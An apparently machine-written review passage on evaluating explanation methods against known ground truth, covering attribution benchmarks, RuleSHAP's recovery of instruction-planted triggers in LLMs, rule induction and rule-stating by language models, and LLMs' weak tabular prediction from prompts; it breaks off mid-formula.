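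Even for simple rules, attributions depend on the reference used for comparison. Suppose the rule is "approve members aged 48 or over", the two conditions are independent and each holds half the time, and a 40-year-old member is refused. Compared with an approved applicant, age accounts for the whole change of −1 and membership for none of it. Compared with the average applicant, as in interventional SHAP, membership gets 0.125 and age −0.375. Someone who wants to know what to change needs the first comparison, but the second better shows that membership helped.

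### What three recent studies counted as correct

Piaggesi and colleagues used SENECA to test their explanation method, ILLUME. ILLUME trains a network to recode each row with a linear transformation that can differ between rows, then fits one simple model to the recoded rows. In *WISCA*, Banegas-Luna, Pérez-Sánchez and Martínez-Cortés (2025) used labels computed from formulas to test a method for combining conflicting explanations into a consensus. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues took their answers from a trained network.

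| Study | Model explained | Correct answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piaggesi and colleagues | The synthetic classifier itself | Slopes at the nearest boundary point, or the rule that applies | Cosine similarity, or closeness of the rules' bounds |
| Banegas-Luna and colleagues | Six kinds of trained model | The features in the formula | Credit for ranking those features high |
| Miró-Nicolau and colleagues | A trained network | Change in output when a feature drops by one level | Overlap and divergence between two distributions of importance |

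Piaggesi and colleagues generated five classifiers of each SENECA type for each number of features and explained 2,048 rows per classifier. Cosine similarity is 1 when two attributions point in the same direction, whatever their size, and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Features in the formula + noise features | ILLUME | Logistic regression | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 0 | 0.588 | 0.275 | 0.420 | 0.303 |
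| 8 + 0 | 0.476 | 0.217 | 0.267 | 0.350 |
| 16 + 0 | 0.181 | 0.107 | 0.102 | 0.030 |
| 16 + 16 | 0.133 | 0.092 | 0.076 | 0.031 |
| 16 + 48 | 0.077 | 0.080 | 0.054 | 0.030 |

ILLUME leads in most rows, but with 64 features a logistic regression fitted to the classifier's outputs does as well, and no method scores far above zero. SHAP's low scores don't show that it misdescribed the classifiers, because it measures something different. SENECA's answers are slopes and ILLUME produces weights, whereas SHAP values measure how far a feature moves the output from its average. On a linear function, a feature with a positive slope gets a negative SHAP value whenever its value is below average. If values fall above and below the average equally often, even exact SHAP values will have an average cosine similarity of zero with the slopes.

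Banegas-Luna and colleagues generated six tables with 10 to 75 features. In one, a row is labelled 0 if F2 × F3 / F9 is less than F17 and 1 otherwise, and the other 16 features are noise. They trained six kinds of model ten times each and kept the best of each kind. A feature in the formula earns 1 if an explanation ranks it first, a half if second, a third if third and so on, while noise features earn nothing. An explanation's score is its total divided by the highest possible total. It gets the full score if it ranks every feature in the formula above the noise, regardless of their order or the signs and sizes it assigns them.

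WISCA, their consensus method, rescales the attributions from several methods to a range of 0 to 1 and averages them. It found all the expected features in four of the six tables. But the blame problem remains, because the correct answer comes from the formula. Banegas-Luna and colleagues noticed that one rival, a vote among the methods, did badly on exactly the three tables where a nearest-neighbour model had trained poorly. They concluded that voting is sensitive to the model's accuracy. But if that model hadn't learned the formula, a faithful explanation should have missed some of the features. In regression problems, WISCA also gives less weight to rows where the model's prediction is far off, which are the rows that would show how the model differs from the formula.

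Miró-Nicolau and colleagues avoid this by ignoring the formula after training the network. Their table has three features, each with 101 levels from 0 to 1, and a label that depends on whether a weighted sum of sines exceeds 0.6. Lowering a feature by one level gives another value the table can contain, so the network never receives an impossible row.

| Method | Overlap with the correct answer (1 is perfect) |
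|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.980 |
| LORE, which fits a small decision tree near the row | 0.784 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.636 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.560 |

A change in output over one small step is almost the definition of a gradient, so the winner is unsurprising. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and KernelSHAP measured each feature against a reference of zero instead of measuring the effect of a small step. One-step changes would also work badly for a rule with sharp thresholds. In the credit union example, age would have zero importance for everyone except non-northern members aged exactly 48.

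### The choice of score

Even when the correct answer is known, the ranking of explanation methods can depend on how researchers measure closeness to it. Suppose the correct attribution is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1).

| Explanation | Euclidean distance (lower is better) | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.44, 0.46, 0.10) | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) | 0.52 | 0.83 | 1 |
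| (5, 4, 1) | 5.83 | 1 | 1 |

The first explanation has nearly the right numbers but swaps the top two features, so it is the best by distance and the worst by rank. The third has the right proportions at ten times the right size, so it is perfect by two measures and very poor by distance. In Rahnama's example, which is meant to show such a reversal, all three measures favour the same explanation. Rahnama prefers rank correlation for tables because users normally see features sorted by importance. That suits a reader who wants to know which features matter most, but it helps less with rule recovery. Pando uses a simpler measure, an F1 score for whether an explanation picks out the right features.

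When Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested six methods on silhouettes of birds, LIME came last on overlap, with 0.293, while the best methods reached 0.380. But LIME came first, with 0.932, on a measure of how well an explanation separates important from unimportant pixels, and the gradient methods scored close to the 0.5 expected by chance. LIME had divided each image into regions before explaining it, which helped it ignore the background but not distribute importance correctly among the parts of the bird. On the table with three features, however, both of their measures ranked the six methods in the same order.

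### Explanations that are rules

Rules need their own scoring method. Piaggesi and colleagues compare the lower and upper bounds that two rules place on each feature, and give a pair of bounds that differ by d a score of 1/(1 + d²). This score depends on the units, so an age threshold of 50 years instead of 48 scores 0.2 if age is measured in years and 0.96 if it is measured in decades. On SENECA's rule-based classifiers with 16 features, a decision tree fitted directly to the classifier's outputs scored 0.266 and ILLUME scored 0.240. Piaggesi and colleagues expected the tree to do well because SENECA builds these classifiers from decision trees.

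Sovrano (2025), in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, tested rule extraction on language models by planting rules through instructions. Each row of the data is a topic related to climate, health or gender equality, and each of the five models has between 4,179 and 10,544 topics. Each model rated its topics from 1 to 5 on 11 features, such as how common, positive or interdisciplinary a topic is. It then wrote an explanation of every topic, and Sovrano measured properties of the text such as length, readability and subjectivity.

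A program outside the model checked the ratings and added an instruction to the prompt whenever they met a condition. There were three sets of conditions:

1. Topics rated 4 or lower for commonness get a one-sentence explanation, and the rest get several paragraphs.
2. Topics rated at most 2 for commonness and at least 3 for positivity get several paragraphs. If positivity is at least 4, the model must also frame the topic negatively.
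3. The second set applies, and topics rated 1, 3 or 5 for interdisciplinarity get convoluted wording.

Pairing the conditions with the properties they should affect gives 14 triggers to recover. Three involve one feature, five join two features with "and", and six come from the third set.

Sovrano compared SHAP with RuleFit, an existing method that grows many small decision trees and treats each path through a tree as a candidate rule. RuleFit then fits a linear formula to the candidates, with a penalty that removes most of them. Sovrano's combination, RuleSHAP, first calculates the average size of each feature's SHAP values and adds their standard deviation. Features with high totals are more likely to appear in the trees, and rules that use them get a smaller penalty:

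$$\min_w\ \tfrac12\lVert v-Xw\rVert^2+\alpha\sum_j\frac{|w_j|}{\rho_j+\varepsilon}.$$

Here v holds the measured property for every topic, X records which rules apply to which topics, w holds the rules' coefficients, and ρⱼ is the average SHAP importance of the features in rule j. The constant α sets the strength of the penalty, and ε prevents division by zero.

The strictest score counts a trigger as recovered only if the top-ranked rule has exactly the right conditions. These are the numbers out of 14:

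| Language model | RuleFit | RuleSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3 | 8 |

RuleSHAP recovered 40 of 70 triggers, RuleFit recovered 22, and an ordinary decision tree recovered none. Most of the gain came from steering the trees towards features with high SHAP values. Without that step, RuleSHAP recovered one trigger for Llama 3.1 8B instead of seven. SHAP alone produced no rules. Sovrano scored it on whether it ranked relevant features first, and it got 0.42 on the GPT models and 0.33 on the Llama models.

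RuleSHAP's advantage over RuleFit nearly disappears under a more forgiving score, which Sovrano used to check whether the top rule picked out the same topics as the trigger, whatever its wording. The median Matthews correlation was 0.76 for RuleSHAP and 0.75 for RuleFit, so RuleFit's inexact rules evidently covered much the same topics as the exact ones. Exact recovery would matter more on a new set of topics whose ratings are related differently, because two rules that agree here could pick out different topics there.

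RuleSHAP recovered 67% of the triggers with one feature, 72% of those joined by "and" and 40% of those from the third set. A single rule of this kind can limit a feature to only one range, so it can't express "1, 3 or 5". The successes in the third set presumably come from the conditions it shares with the second. RuleSHAP also produced between 943 and 2,316 rules per language model, so anyone reading them needs the ranking.

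Recovery was easier because the extraction methods received the same ratings that the program used to apply the triggers, and because a five-point scale allows only four thresholds per feature. Inputs cut at the right salaries and ages helped NeuroRule in a similar way. However, a language model may not follow an added instruction, which brings back the blame problem. The distance correlation between commonness and length, which is 0 for unrelated quantities and at most 1, ranged from 0.15 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. Sovrano treats extracted rules as unreliable when this correlation is low. The conditions are also in a program outside the model, so the weights contain no planted rule for a white-box method to find.

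## Logical rules over objects: learning a rule and stating it

RuleFit and RuleSHAP infer a rule from a model's outputs, but researchers can also ask a language model to state its rule. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) tests how well models apply a hidden rule and how well they state it, using a task psychologists designed for people.

Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman published the original experiment in 2016. Volunteers worked out the meaning of an invented word, such as "wudsy", from examples. Each object has one of three sizes, three colours and three shapes, so there are 27 different objects. They appear in groups of one to five. The learner decides which objects in a group are wudsy, sees the right answers and moves on to the next group. After 25 groups, the learner has seen about 75 objects. Loo and colleagues gave language models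 the same groups as text, with descriptions such as "medium blue rectangle", and kept all earlier answers in the prompt.

There are 112 hidden rules. In 34 of them, called propositional rules, the label depends only on the object's own features, joined by "and", "or", "not" or exclusive-or. The other 78 also need quantifiers, such as "there is another object that" or "all other objects", so the label depends on the rest of the group. Here are an easy rule and a hard one, applied to the same three groups:

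| Group | Object | "Not a circle" | "Same colour as another object in the group" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | small blue rectangle | yes | yes |
| 1 | medium green triangle | yes | no |
| 1 | large blue circle | no | yes |
| 2 | large green circle | no | no |
| 2 | small yellow triangle | yes | no |
| 3 | small blue rectangle | yes | no |
| 3 | large yellow circle | no | no |

Under the hard rule, the small blue rectangle is wudsy in group 1 but not in group 3, so no rule based only on the rectangle's own features can get both right. A learner can still score quite well without the rule, because large groups are more likely to contain two objects of the same colour. If all group sizes are equally common and the objects are random, answering "yes" in groups of three or more and "no" in smaller ones gives 72% accuracy.

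### Accuracy compared with people

Loo and colleagues tested ten models and compared them with about 22 people per rule. These are some of the scores on the last quarter of the objects, when a learner has seen the most evidence:

| Learner | Propositional rules | Rules with quantifiers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 96.9% | 78.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 95.3% | 75.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.7% | 69.7% |
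| GPT-2 (14 groups only) | 70.3% | 70.9% |
| People | 93.2% | 79.2% |

The best models beat the average person on propositional rules, but none did on rules with quantifiers. GPT-4 scored only three points higher than GPT-2, a model from 2019, on rules with quantifiers. Scores varied widely from rule to rule, for people as well as models. GPT-4's score fell in the bottom quarter of human scores on 17% of the rules, about as often as a randomly chosen person's would.

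The high scores on propositional rules are weaker evidence of rule learning than they seem. There are only 27 different objects, so about 91% of those in the last quarter of the list have already appeared in the prompt with their labels. A model that looked up the repeats and guessed the rest at random would score about 96% on that quarter, which is better than people did. Over the whole list, the same strategy would score about 83%. GPT-4 scored 90.8%, so it did better than chance on new objects, though some of the difference could come from guessing the more common label. Looking up repeats works badly for rules with quantifiers, because the same object can have different labels in different groups.

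### Tuning a model to human answers

Accuracy can't show whether a model learns the way people do, so Loo and colleagues also compared answers object by object. For each object, they took the probability that Gemma 7B gave to "True" and the share of people who chose "wudsy". They then calculated R², the share of the variation in human answers across objects that the model's probabilities account for.

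Loo and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma on people's answers to other lists of objects for the same rules, which raised R² on the original lists from about 0.48 to 0.85. The tuned model fit people's answers better than the best earlier model, a Bayesian program that builds candidate rules from a fixed set of logical operators. Fine-tuning on the correct labels instead gave 92.7% accuracy but an R² of only 0.58, so the close fit came from reproducing people's mistakes as well as their correct answers. There were exceptions, such as "same colour as another object", a rule that people learned but on which the tuned model stayed near chance.

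To check whether the tuned model had learned a separate trick for each rule, Loo and colleagues tuned another copy on 92 rules and tested it on the other 20. It fitted human answers to those 20 about as well as the copy tuned on all 112. They suggest that the held-out rules share parts with the others. For example, tuning on "not (circle xor blue)" may have helped with the held-out rule "circle xor (not blue)" ("xor" means exclusive-or). But these two formulas express the same rule, since both are true of blue circles and of objects that are neither blue nor circular, and false of everything else. At least one held-out rule was therefore already in the tuning data under another formula, and the test would be stronger if it also held out every equivalent formula.

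Two further rules depended on whether a shape has the majority or the minority colour, an idea found in none of the other 112 rules. Tuning on those 112 rules made almost no difference to the results on these two. Adding the minority rule to the tuning data raised R² on the majority rule from 0 to only 0.22.

### Asking GPT-4 for its rule

In a separate experiment, GPT-4 had to state its current rule before labelling each new group. Loo and colleagues turned these statements into code to check them against the labels.

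| | Propositional rules | Rules with quantifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels in the last quarter | 93.4% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4's labels that agree with its stated rule | 96.3% | 95.5% (sample of 16 rules) |
| Known labels that the stated rule explains | 90.1% | 76.6% (sample of 16 rules) |
| Hidden rules that the final statement matches | 44.1% | 0% |

The Bayesian program's best rule matched 82.4% of the propositional rules and 22.7% of those with quantifiers. No comparable human figure exists, because people in the 2016 experiment described rules that were much less specific than the ones they seemed to apply.

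Some of GPT-4's final statements show what went wrong:

| Hidden rule | GPT-4's final rule | Known labels explained |
|---|---|---|
| Not a circle | Triangle or rectangle | 100% |
| If not blue, then not a circle | Blue, or green and not a circle, or a yellow rectangle or triangle | 100% |
| If a circle, then blue | Rectangle or triangle | 93% |
| Circle or blue, but not both | Large green circle or medium yellow circle | 71% |
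| Same colour as another object | Large circle, medium triangle, or small circle that isn't green | 39% |

"If not blue, then not a circle" and "if a circle, then blue" are logically the same rule. GPT-4 stated it correctly after one list of objects but missed the blue circles after another, so its success depended partly on the examples. For rules with quantifiers, it mostly listed kinds of object that had been wudsy before. Only 4.4% of its statements in the sample referred to the rest of the group, even though the instructions mentioned that the rule might do so.

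GPT-4 failed to state any of the three exclusive-or rules, which have the same form as the patient-distance condition in the welfare benefit. Its final statements explained 74%, 71% and 53% of the known labels. It must have classified objects more accurately than this when it was not asked for a rule, because it averaged 98.7% over 34 rules. Even if all its errors fell on these three rules, it would still have labelled about 85% of their late objects correctly.

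Loo and colleagues think the simplest explanation for the 96% agreement between labels and statements is that both came from a common representation of the rule. But GPT-4 wrote the rule first, so its labels could simply follow that text. Agreement would then be high even if the statements were not faithful to how GPT-4 normally classified. The lower accuracy in this experiment, 93.4% instead of 98.7%, is consistent with this. However, when Loo and colleagues ran GPT-4 again in March 2025 with instructions that also asked for the rule first, it scored 98.7% on propositional rules, so stating a rule does not necessarily make the labels less accurate.

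### ArticulateRules

*Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) had earlier tested separately whether models can learn a rule and whether they can state it. It introduced ArticulateRules, a dataset of short strings such as "pig dog 4 cat lizard". A simple rule, such as "contains the word 'lizard'", labels each string true or false. The dataset has 29 kinds of rule and three tasks, in which the model classifies a new string, chooses between the correct rule and a wrong one, or writes the rule in its own words.

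The dataset also alters strings in 15 ways, for example by changing the case of a word, misspelling it or replacing "paris" with "parisian". These altered strings test whether a model still follows the rule on unfamiliar inputs. They also help define the rule, since ordinary lower-case strings can't show whether "DOG" counts as "dog".

| Model | Ordinary strings | Unusual strings | Multiple choice | Free-form statement |
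|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curie (13 billion parameters) | 93.8% | 76.1% | 43.8% | 1.0% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 99.0% | 89.8% | 44.8% | 7.3% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 93.1% | 100% | 71.9% |

Each model's scores cover only the three kinds of rule it classified best, so they overstate its overall performance and are not all based on the same rules. Even so, GPT-3 classified almost as well as GPT-4 but could rarely state the rule.

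Sherburn and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 until it classified both ordinary and unusual strings with over 90% accuracy on ten kinds of rule. It stated the correct rule in none of 200 attempts. For each kind, they also trained it on correct explanations of the other nine, but its score stayed at zero for seven of the ten kinds and rose above 15% for only one. After similar training for the multiple-choice task, it scored above chance on nine of the ten. Recognising a rule was evidently easier than writing it, although a model might also pick the option that most resembles the examples.

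However, the fine-tuned model may not have learned exactly the intended rules. When Sherburn and colleagues left Markdown formatting out of the training alterations and then tested the model on it, accuracy exceeded 90% for only three of the ten rules. The model may therefore have failed to state the hidden rule partly because it had not learned it.

### Newer models

*Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models* (2025), a preliminary study, reports that two larger open models, Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 3.3 70B, have since overtaken GPT-4 at stating wudsy rules. However, it used a slightly different measure and had ChatGPT grade the models.

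In the same study, the researchers examined the internal activity of a small Llama model that labelled an object and then stated the rule. They copied this activity between a normal run and one in which they had disturbed the examples' labels. For the two rules they report, this could change the model's label for the new object, but the stated rule never changed with it. When they instead swapped the label the model had just written, the stated rule changed about 90% of the time. This suggests the model made up a rule to fit its answer. They ran each rule only once, and the model was too small to do both tasks reliably, so the result may not hold for larger models.

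In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) used 480 puzzles in which pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden transformation. The solver must state the transformation and apply it to a new grid. When the grids were written as numbers, OpenAI's o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles. For about 27% of those correct answers, its stated rule was wrong or used a pattern the designers had not intended. The figure for people was about 7%, though about a fifth of their rules were missing or too unclear to classify. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to return the middle colour. Claude Sonnet 4 instead looked for the rarest colour codes and returned the second smallest, which happened to be the correct answer.

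With images, by contrast, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stated the intended rule more often than they produced a correct grid, so they sometimes found the rule but failed to apply it. o3 stated the rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced only 29.2% of the grids correctly. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%.

In *HERO'S JOURNEY*, a text game by Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026), a guardian's class and role determine which weapon defeats it. One kind of rule includes an exception, such as class deciding the size of the weapon unless the guardian is a chirurgeon, who always requires a great weapon. Across six models and eight tasks, models that stated the rules better also tended to play more efficiently. The correlation was 0.54, compared with 0.85 for the seven human participants. Some models, especially Gemini 3.1 Flash, played fairly well but could barely state the rule. Copying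 may partly explain this. On one task, two other models did best when they had only some of the examples needed to work out the rule, because a weapon copied from a short list was more likely to be right.

Other recent results also vary with the task. *Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction* (2026) finds that models that state rules more accurately also answer more questions about images correctly. In *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), models propose examples to discover a hidden category. GPT-5.2-Chat found "animal" in every game, while most models found "artifact" in 30% of games or fewer. In *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026), models only have to state the rule, which is a feature of a language's grammar. When they can't recognise the language, they tend to answer with the feature most languages have.

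### People who predict well without naming the rule

People show the same gap. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict the decisions of a simulated AI. The data were time series, not tables, and each series was a wandering line with either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) hidden among similar bumps. A heatmap highlighted part of the line as the reason for the decision. Depending on the group, 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area covered the peak or valley. The AI followed the hidden rule by design, so the blame problem did not arise.

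After 20 practice trials with feedback, participants predicted 20 more decisions without feedback. Average accuracy was 69.0% when the heatmaps were fully correct, 62.5% when they were 85% correct, 54.4% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%. Guessing would give 50%. The difference between the top two groups was too uncertain to interpret. Many participants who saw fully correct heatmaps stayed near chance, so even these heatmaps helped only some people.

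Baer and colleagues then asked participants what pattern the AI used. Of the 51 people given fully correct heatmaps, 23 had predicted at least 16 of the 20 decisions correctly. Twelve of these 23 named peaks or valleys, nine named something else, such as the trend, and two reported no pattern. Guessing can't account for the 11 who predicted well without naming the rule, because fewer than one person in a group of 51 would be expected to score that high by guessing. Some people also named the rule without predicting well. Of the 17 who named it after being given heatmaps that were 85% correct, only eight predicted at least 16 decisions correctly.

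A short written answer is a rough measure of what someone knows. A person may recognise a valley under the highlight without being able to name it, and another may mention "peaks" without understanding how the AI uses them. An abstract line is also harder to describe than a table with named columns, so a larger share of people might be able to name a rule when the data describe loan applicants.

### What a failure to state the rule shows

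A learner that classifies well but can't state the hidden rule may be looking up old cases or copying from them instead of using a rule. In *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025), o3-mini judged sentences in an artificial language. In many runs it reported that it could not find a general rule and was matching sentences against memorised examples, which apparently described its behaviour accurately.

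The learner may also have a different rule that gives the same labels. *A2RBench* (2026) gives the example of turning 5 and 6 into 10 and 12, which a model could do by doubling every number or by using a complicated formula that happens to fit the examples. A faithful statement of the learner's rule would then fail as rule recovery, as with the guarantor-only model. Beger and colleagues found that the models' grids matched the models' stated rules in over 90% of the cases checked, so the models probably did use many of the unintended rules they stated.

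The remaining possibility is that the learner follows the hidden rule but can't put it into words. This is the hardest to establish because it requires ruling out the other two. GPT-4's results on exclusive-or rules and the people who predicted well without naming peaks or valleys may be examples, but neither experiment ruled out both alternatives. Asking a model to pick the rule from a list can help, since it may still recognise a rule it failed to write. Rules may be harder to state in full when they involve exact numbers, such as thresholds in a numeric table or the weights a model learned to give its preferences.

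Researchers could easily test the propositional wudsy rules more fully. They could leave a few of the 27 objects out of the examples, then ask the model to label all 27 one at a time. The labels would show the model's whole rule for single objects, which researchers could compare with both the hidden rule and the stated one. If the labels matched the hidden rule even on the objects left out, but the stated rule did not, the model would very likely have learned a rule that it failed to put into words.

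## Tables placed in a language model's prompt

The objects in the wudsy experiments had only three features, with three values each. Ordinary tables have more columns, many of them numeric. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, tested whether a language model can learn from such a table when the whole table is in its prompt. They used Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. Each request contained the training rows with their labels and the test rows without them, as comma-separated plain text. Claude had to label every test row. It could write out an analysis first, but it had no tools and could not run code.

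The main experiments used 11 tables from an initial set of 19 small ones, 17 real and two synthetic. On the normalised scale, 0 means always giving the most common label and 1 means matching the best of eight classical methods, including nearest neighbours, random forests and logistic regression. Claude scored about 0.42, with a raw accuracy of 64.3%.

### Tables the model already knows

A model can label a public table correctly because the table was in its training data. To detect this, Garnelo and Czarnecki removed every row of one class from the training rows, then asked for the labels of the removed rows. Iris, for example, is a table of flower measurements from three species. If the prompt shows only two species, a method that learns only from those rows cannot answer with the third, so it should score zero, as all eight classical methods did. Claude labelled the missing class almost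 perfectly on Iris and on a breast cancer table, and did well on tables about wine and banknotes. The columns had numbers for names, so if Claude recognised these tables, it did so from their values.

A model could score high on this probe without having memorised the table. The standard instructions mention classes 0 and 1, so a model given only class 0 in training, followed by test rows that look different, could guess class 1. That could explain the result on the banknotes table, which has four columns. It is a less likely explanation for the breast cancer table, which has 30, because Claude did badly on other tables of that width.

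Other researchers have found memorised tables in different ways. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (Gorla and Puduppully, 2026) reports that Bordt and colleagues showed in 2024 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised all of Iris and Wine. Gorla and Puduppully searched the training data of Tabula-8B, a language model fine-tuned on tables, and found complete copies of some of its test data. Tabula-8B's median gain over always giving the most common label was 2.5 percentage points on tasks with two classes and slightly below zero on tasks with several. Its accuracy on a table about strokes was 94.9%, exactly the same as always giving the most common label.

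Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, hid a fifth of the values in a row and asked models to pick the right ones from five options. They found signs of prior exposure for four of eight public tables and none for a synthetic table they had made. They warn that such a test can never prove that a model has not seen a table. Their own test found no such signs for a table of mushrooms that has been public for decades.

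This favours synthetic data, but only if the data are new. The rows and rules of the synthetic MONK's problems have been public since 1991. Running the Agrawal generator again gives new rows, but its ten functions are also public. Applying a random rule to new rows avoids both problems.

### Four explanations that failed

Garnelo and Czarnecki tested five possible reasons for Claude's low scores, starting with overlap between the classes. They moved all the rows of one class in five steps along the line joining the centres of the two classes, from complete overlap to full separation. Every method improved, but Claude improved least. With the classes fully separated, the classical methods succeeded, while Claude got only about 40% of the way from the score for always guessing the most common label to full accuracy. But the classes are separated along a combination of columns, so a model still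 has to combine columns to tell them apart.

A language model may have trouble picking out the columns of a table written row by row. One experiment checked this by adding the label itself as an extra column, in the test rows as well, so Claude only had to find that column and copy it. Claude did so almost without error, even among 60 columns.

Claude can therefore read down a column, but format can still matter. In *Robustness is Important*, Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini synthetic data in which the answer was a weighted sum of ten columns plus a little noise. Renaming the columns, for example from "X0" to "First_Variable", changed the average error by as much as 82%. Switching from sentences to JSON, a structured format, changed it by 6% to 8% in one set of tests. By contrast, in *Is It Still Worth Training a Classical Model*, Ding (2026) compared two formats on 18 business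 tables with two small GPT-4.1 models and found a median difference in error of only 0.003. The two findings are compatible because Liu and colleagues measured the size of each change regardless of direction, whereas gains and losses can cancel out in Ding's median. Format can change the result on a particular table even if no format is better in general.

The third possible cause was that language models split numbers into pieces of a few digits. Rounding the values to one, four or eight decimal places made no difference. Rounding also shortens the prompt, so the prompt's length alone is probably not the problem either.

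Finally, Claude had to label all the test rows in one reply, which might leave too little computation for each. Sending the rows in two or four groups didn't help. The normalised score was 0.422 with all the rows together, 0.412 with two groups and 0.407 with four. The smallest groups still had seven or eight rows, so asking for one row at a time might make a difference.

### More columns, worse predictions

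The number of columns mattered. To vary it without changing the task, Garnelo and Czarnecki used random projections, in which each new column is a randomly weighted sum of the original ones. With weights of 0.4 and 0.9, for example, a row with the values 0.5 and 0.2 gets 0.38 in the new column. Drawing more sets of weights gives more columns.

As the number of columns grew, the classical methods stayed level or improved, because more sums preserve more of the original information. Claude was the only method that got worse, and its normalised score fell by about 0.009 per added column. With about 16 or more columns, it did no better on most tables than always predicting the most common label.

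A second experiment shows more clearly that the extra columns caused the problem. Garnelo and Czarnecki took 20 synthetic tasks with only two columns, such as a checkerboard and a pair of interlocking half-moons, and projected them into 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 columns. Every column was then a mixture of the same two numbers, like the redundant features of Barr and colleagues, so almost any two columns contained all the information a method needed. The classical methods' scores again stayed level or improved as columns were added, while Claude's fell quickly.

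Claude's failure after a random projection doesn't show that it would also fail on the fictional welfare benefit, with its 64 features, because a random projection spreads the information over every column, while the welfare rule ignores most of its columns. In the copying test, at the opposite extreme, one column contains the whole answer. Neither experiment covers the case in between, a short rule with thresholds on two or three columns, surrounded by noise features. A model that can't learn a rule from its prompt can't be used to test explanations of that rule, which is one reason to train the rule into the model's weights, as in Pando.

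### What Claude's answers resemble

To find out how Claude makes predictions, Garnelo and Czarnecki compared its predictions with those of 252 versions of classical methods. On each two-column task, they showed Claude 60 labelled points and had it label a grid of 400 others. They repeated this ten times in different orders and took the majority answer for each point.

A Gaussian process, a method that tends to give nearby points the same label, matched Claude most closely, agreeing with it on 91.6% of the grid. Copying the label of the nearest point gave 91.0% agreement. The best matches for a second model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, were also methods based on distance. This ranking suggests that both models compared new points with nearby examples, though 91% agreement alone is limited evidence of a shared method, because any two methods that learn a task well will agree on most of the grid.

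On the wider tables, no classical method agreed with Claude on more than 64.8% of rows, and the best 30 all fell between 64.0% and 64.8%. Garnelo and Czarnecki then asked whether Claude might be following a classical method but giving the commonest label more and more often as columns were added. They gave each classical method random replacements of this kind, at a rate that depended on the number of columns:

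$$z_d=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(ad+b)}}.$$

Here d is the number of columns and z is the probability of replacing a prediction with the most common label. The researchers chose a and b to maximise agreement with Claude. Agreement rose by at most 0.64 percentage points, so they concluded that Claude was not simply a noisy version of a classical method.

That conclusion is too strong, because the test would miss a noisy copy of the nearest-neighbour method. For example, a program might follow the nearest neighbour half the time and otherwise give the most common label. If the nearest-neighbour method gives the most common label on half the rows, it agrees with the program on 75% of all rows. Adding the same kind of noise to the nearest-neighbour method, at the same rate, leaves the expected agreement at 75%, because the random replacements fall on different rows.

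For the wider tables, Claude's answers also came from single runs rather than a majority vote over ten. Claude's answers are sampled randomly, and if two runs on the same prompt often disagree, no other method can closely match a single run. Running Claude several times on each wide table would show how much agreement is possible.

### The rule Claude stated

Garnelo and Czarnecki also asked Claude to explain its predictions on the 20 two-column tasks. Each task had its own request, which gave Claude 160 labelled and 40 unlabelled points. Claude had to return 40 predictions, an explanation of its rule in words, and the same rule as a short line of runnable code. Garnelo and Czarnecki ran the code to draw the boundary that the rule implied, then judged by eye whether the predictions and the rule matched the pattern that had generated the data.

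| Predictions match the data | Stated rule matches the data | Tasks | Does the rule contradict the predictions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 6 | Not noticeably |
| Yes | No | 4 | Yes |
| No | No | 10 | Not measured |

The stated rule was therefore wrong about the data in 14 of the 20 tasks. This figure measures rule recovery, not how often the explanations were unfaithful. In the ten tasks where both the rule and the predictions were wrong, Claude may have followed its stated rule exactly, so the rule contradicted the predictions in at least four tasks and at most 14. Garnelo and Czarnecki could have narrowed this range by running each rule on the 40 test points and counting how often it gave Claude's answer.

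The required format may also have ruled out a faithful answer. If Claude labels a point by looking at its neighbours, an accurate rule in code would have to include the 160 labelled points. A short formula in the two coordinates can't do that, so Claude would have had to give a different rule. Some models in the experiments on logical rules may have had the same problem, if they judged new cases by looking up old ones.

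Claude predicted poorly on half of the tasks, which is surprising for a model that can supposedly handle two columns. Asking for a rule may have changed how Claude made its predictions, as Herrewijnen and colleagues warn. Running the same 40 points without asking for an explanation would show whether it did.

### Stated factors and the factors that matter

Li, Xu and Li (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations*, compared models' stated reasons with their behaviour. Their protocol, STaDS, covers nine models and 15 tables, including the three MONK's problems. A model labels the rows and, in a separate request, ranks the features by importance. The researchers then delete one column at a time from every row, ask for the labels again, and rank the features by how much accuracy falls. They compare the two rankings with Spearman's correlation,

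$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_j (r_j-s_j)^2}{m(m^2-1)},$$

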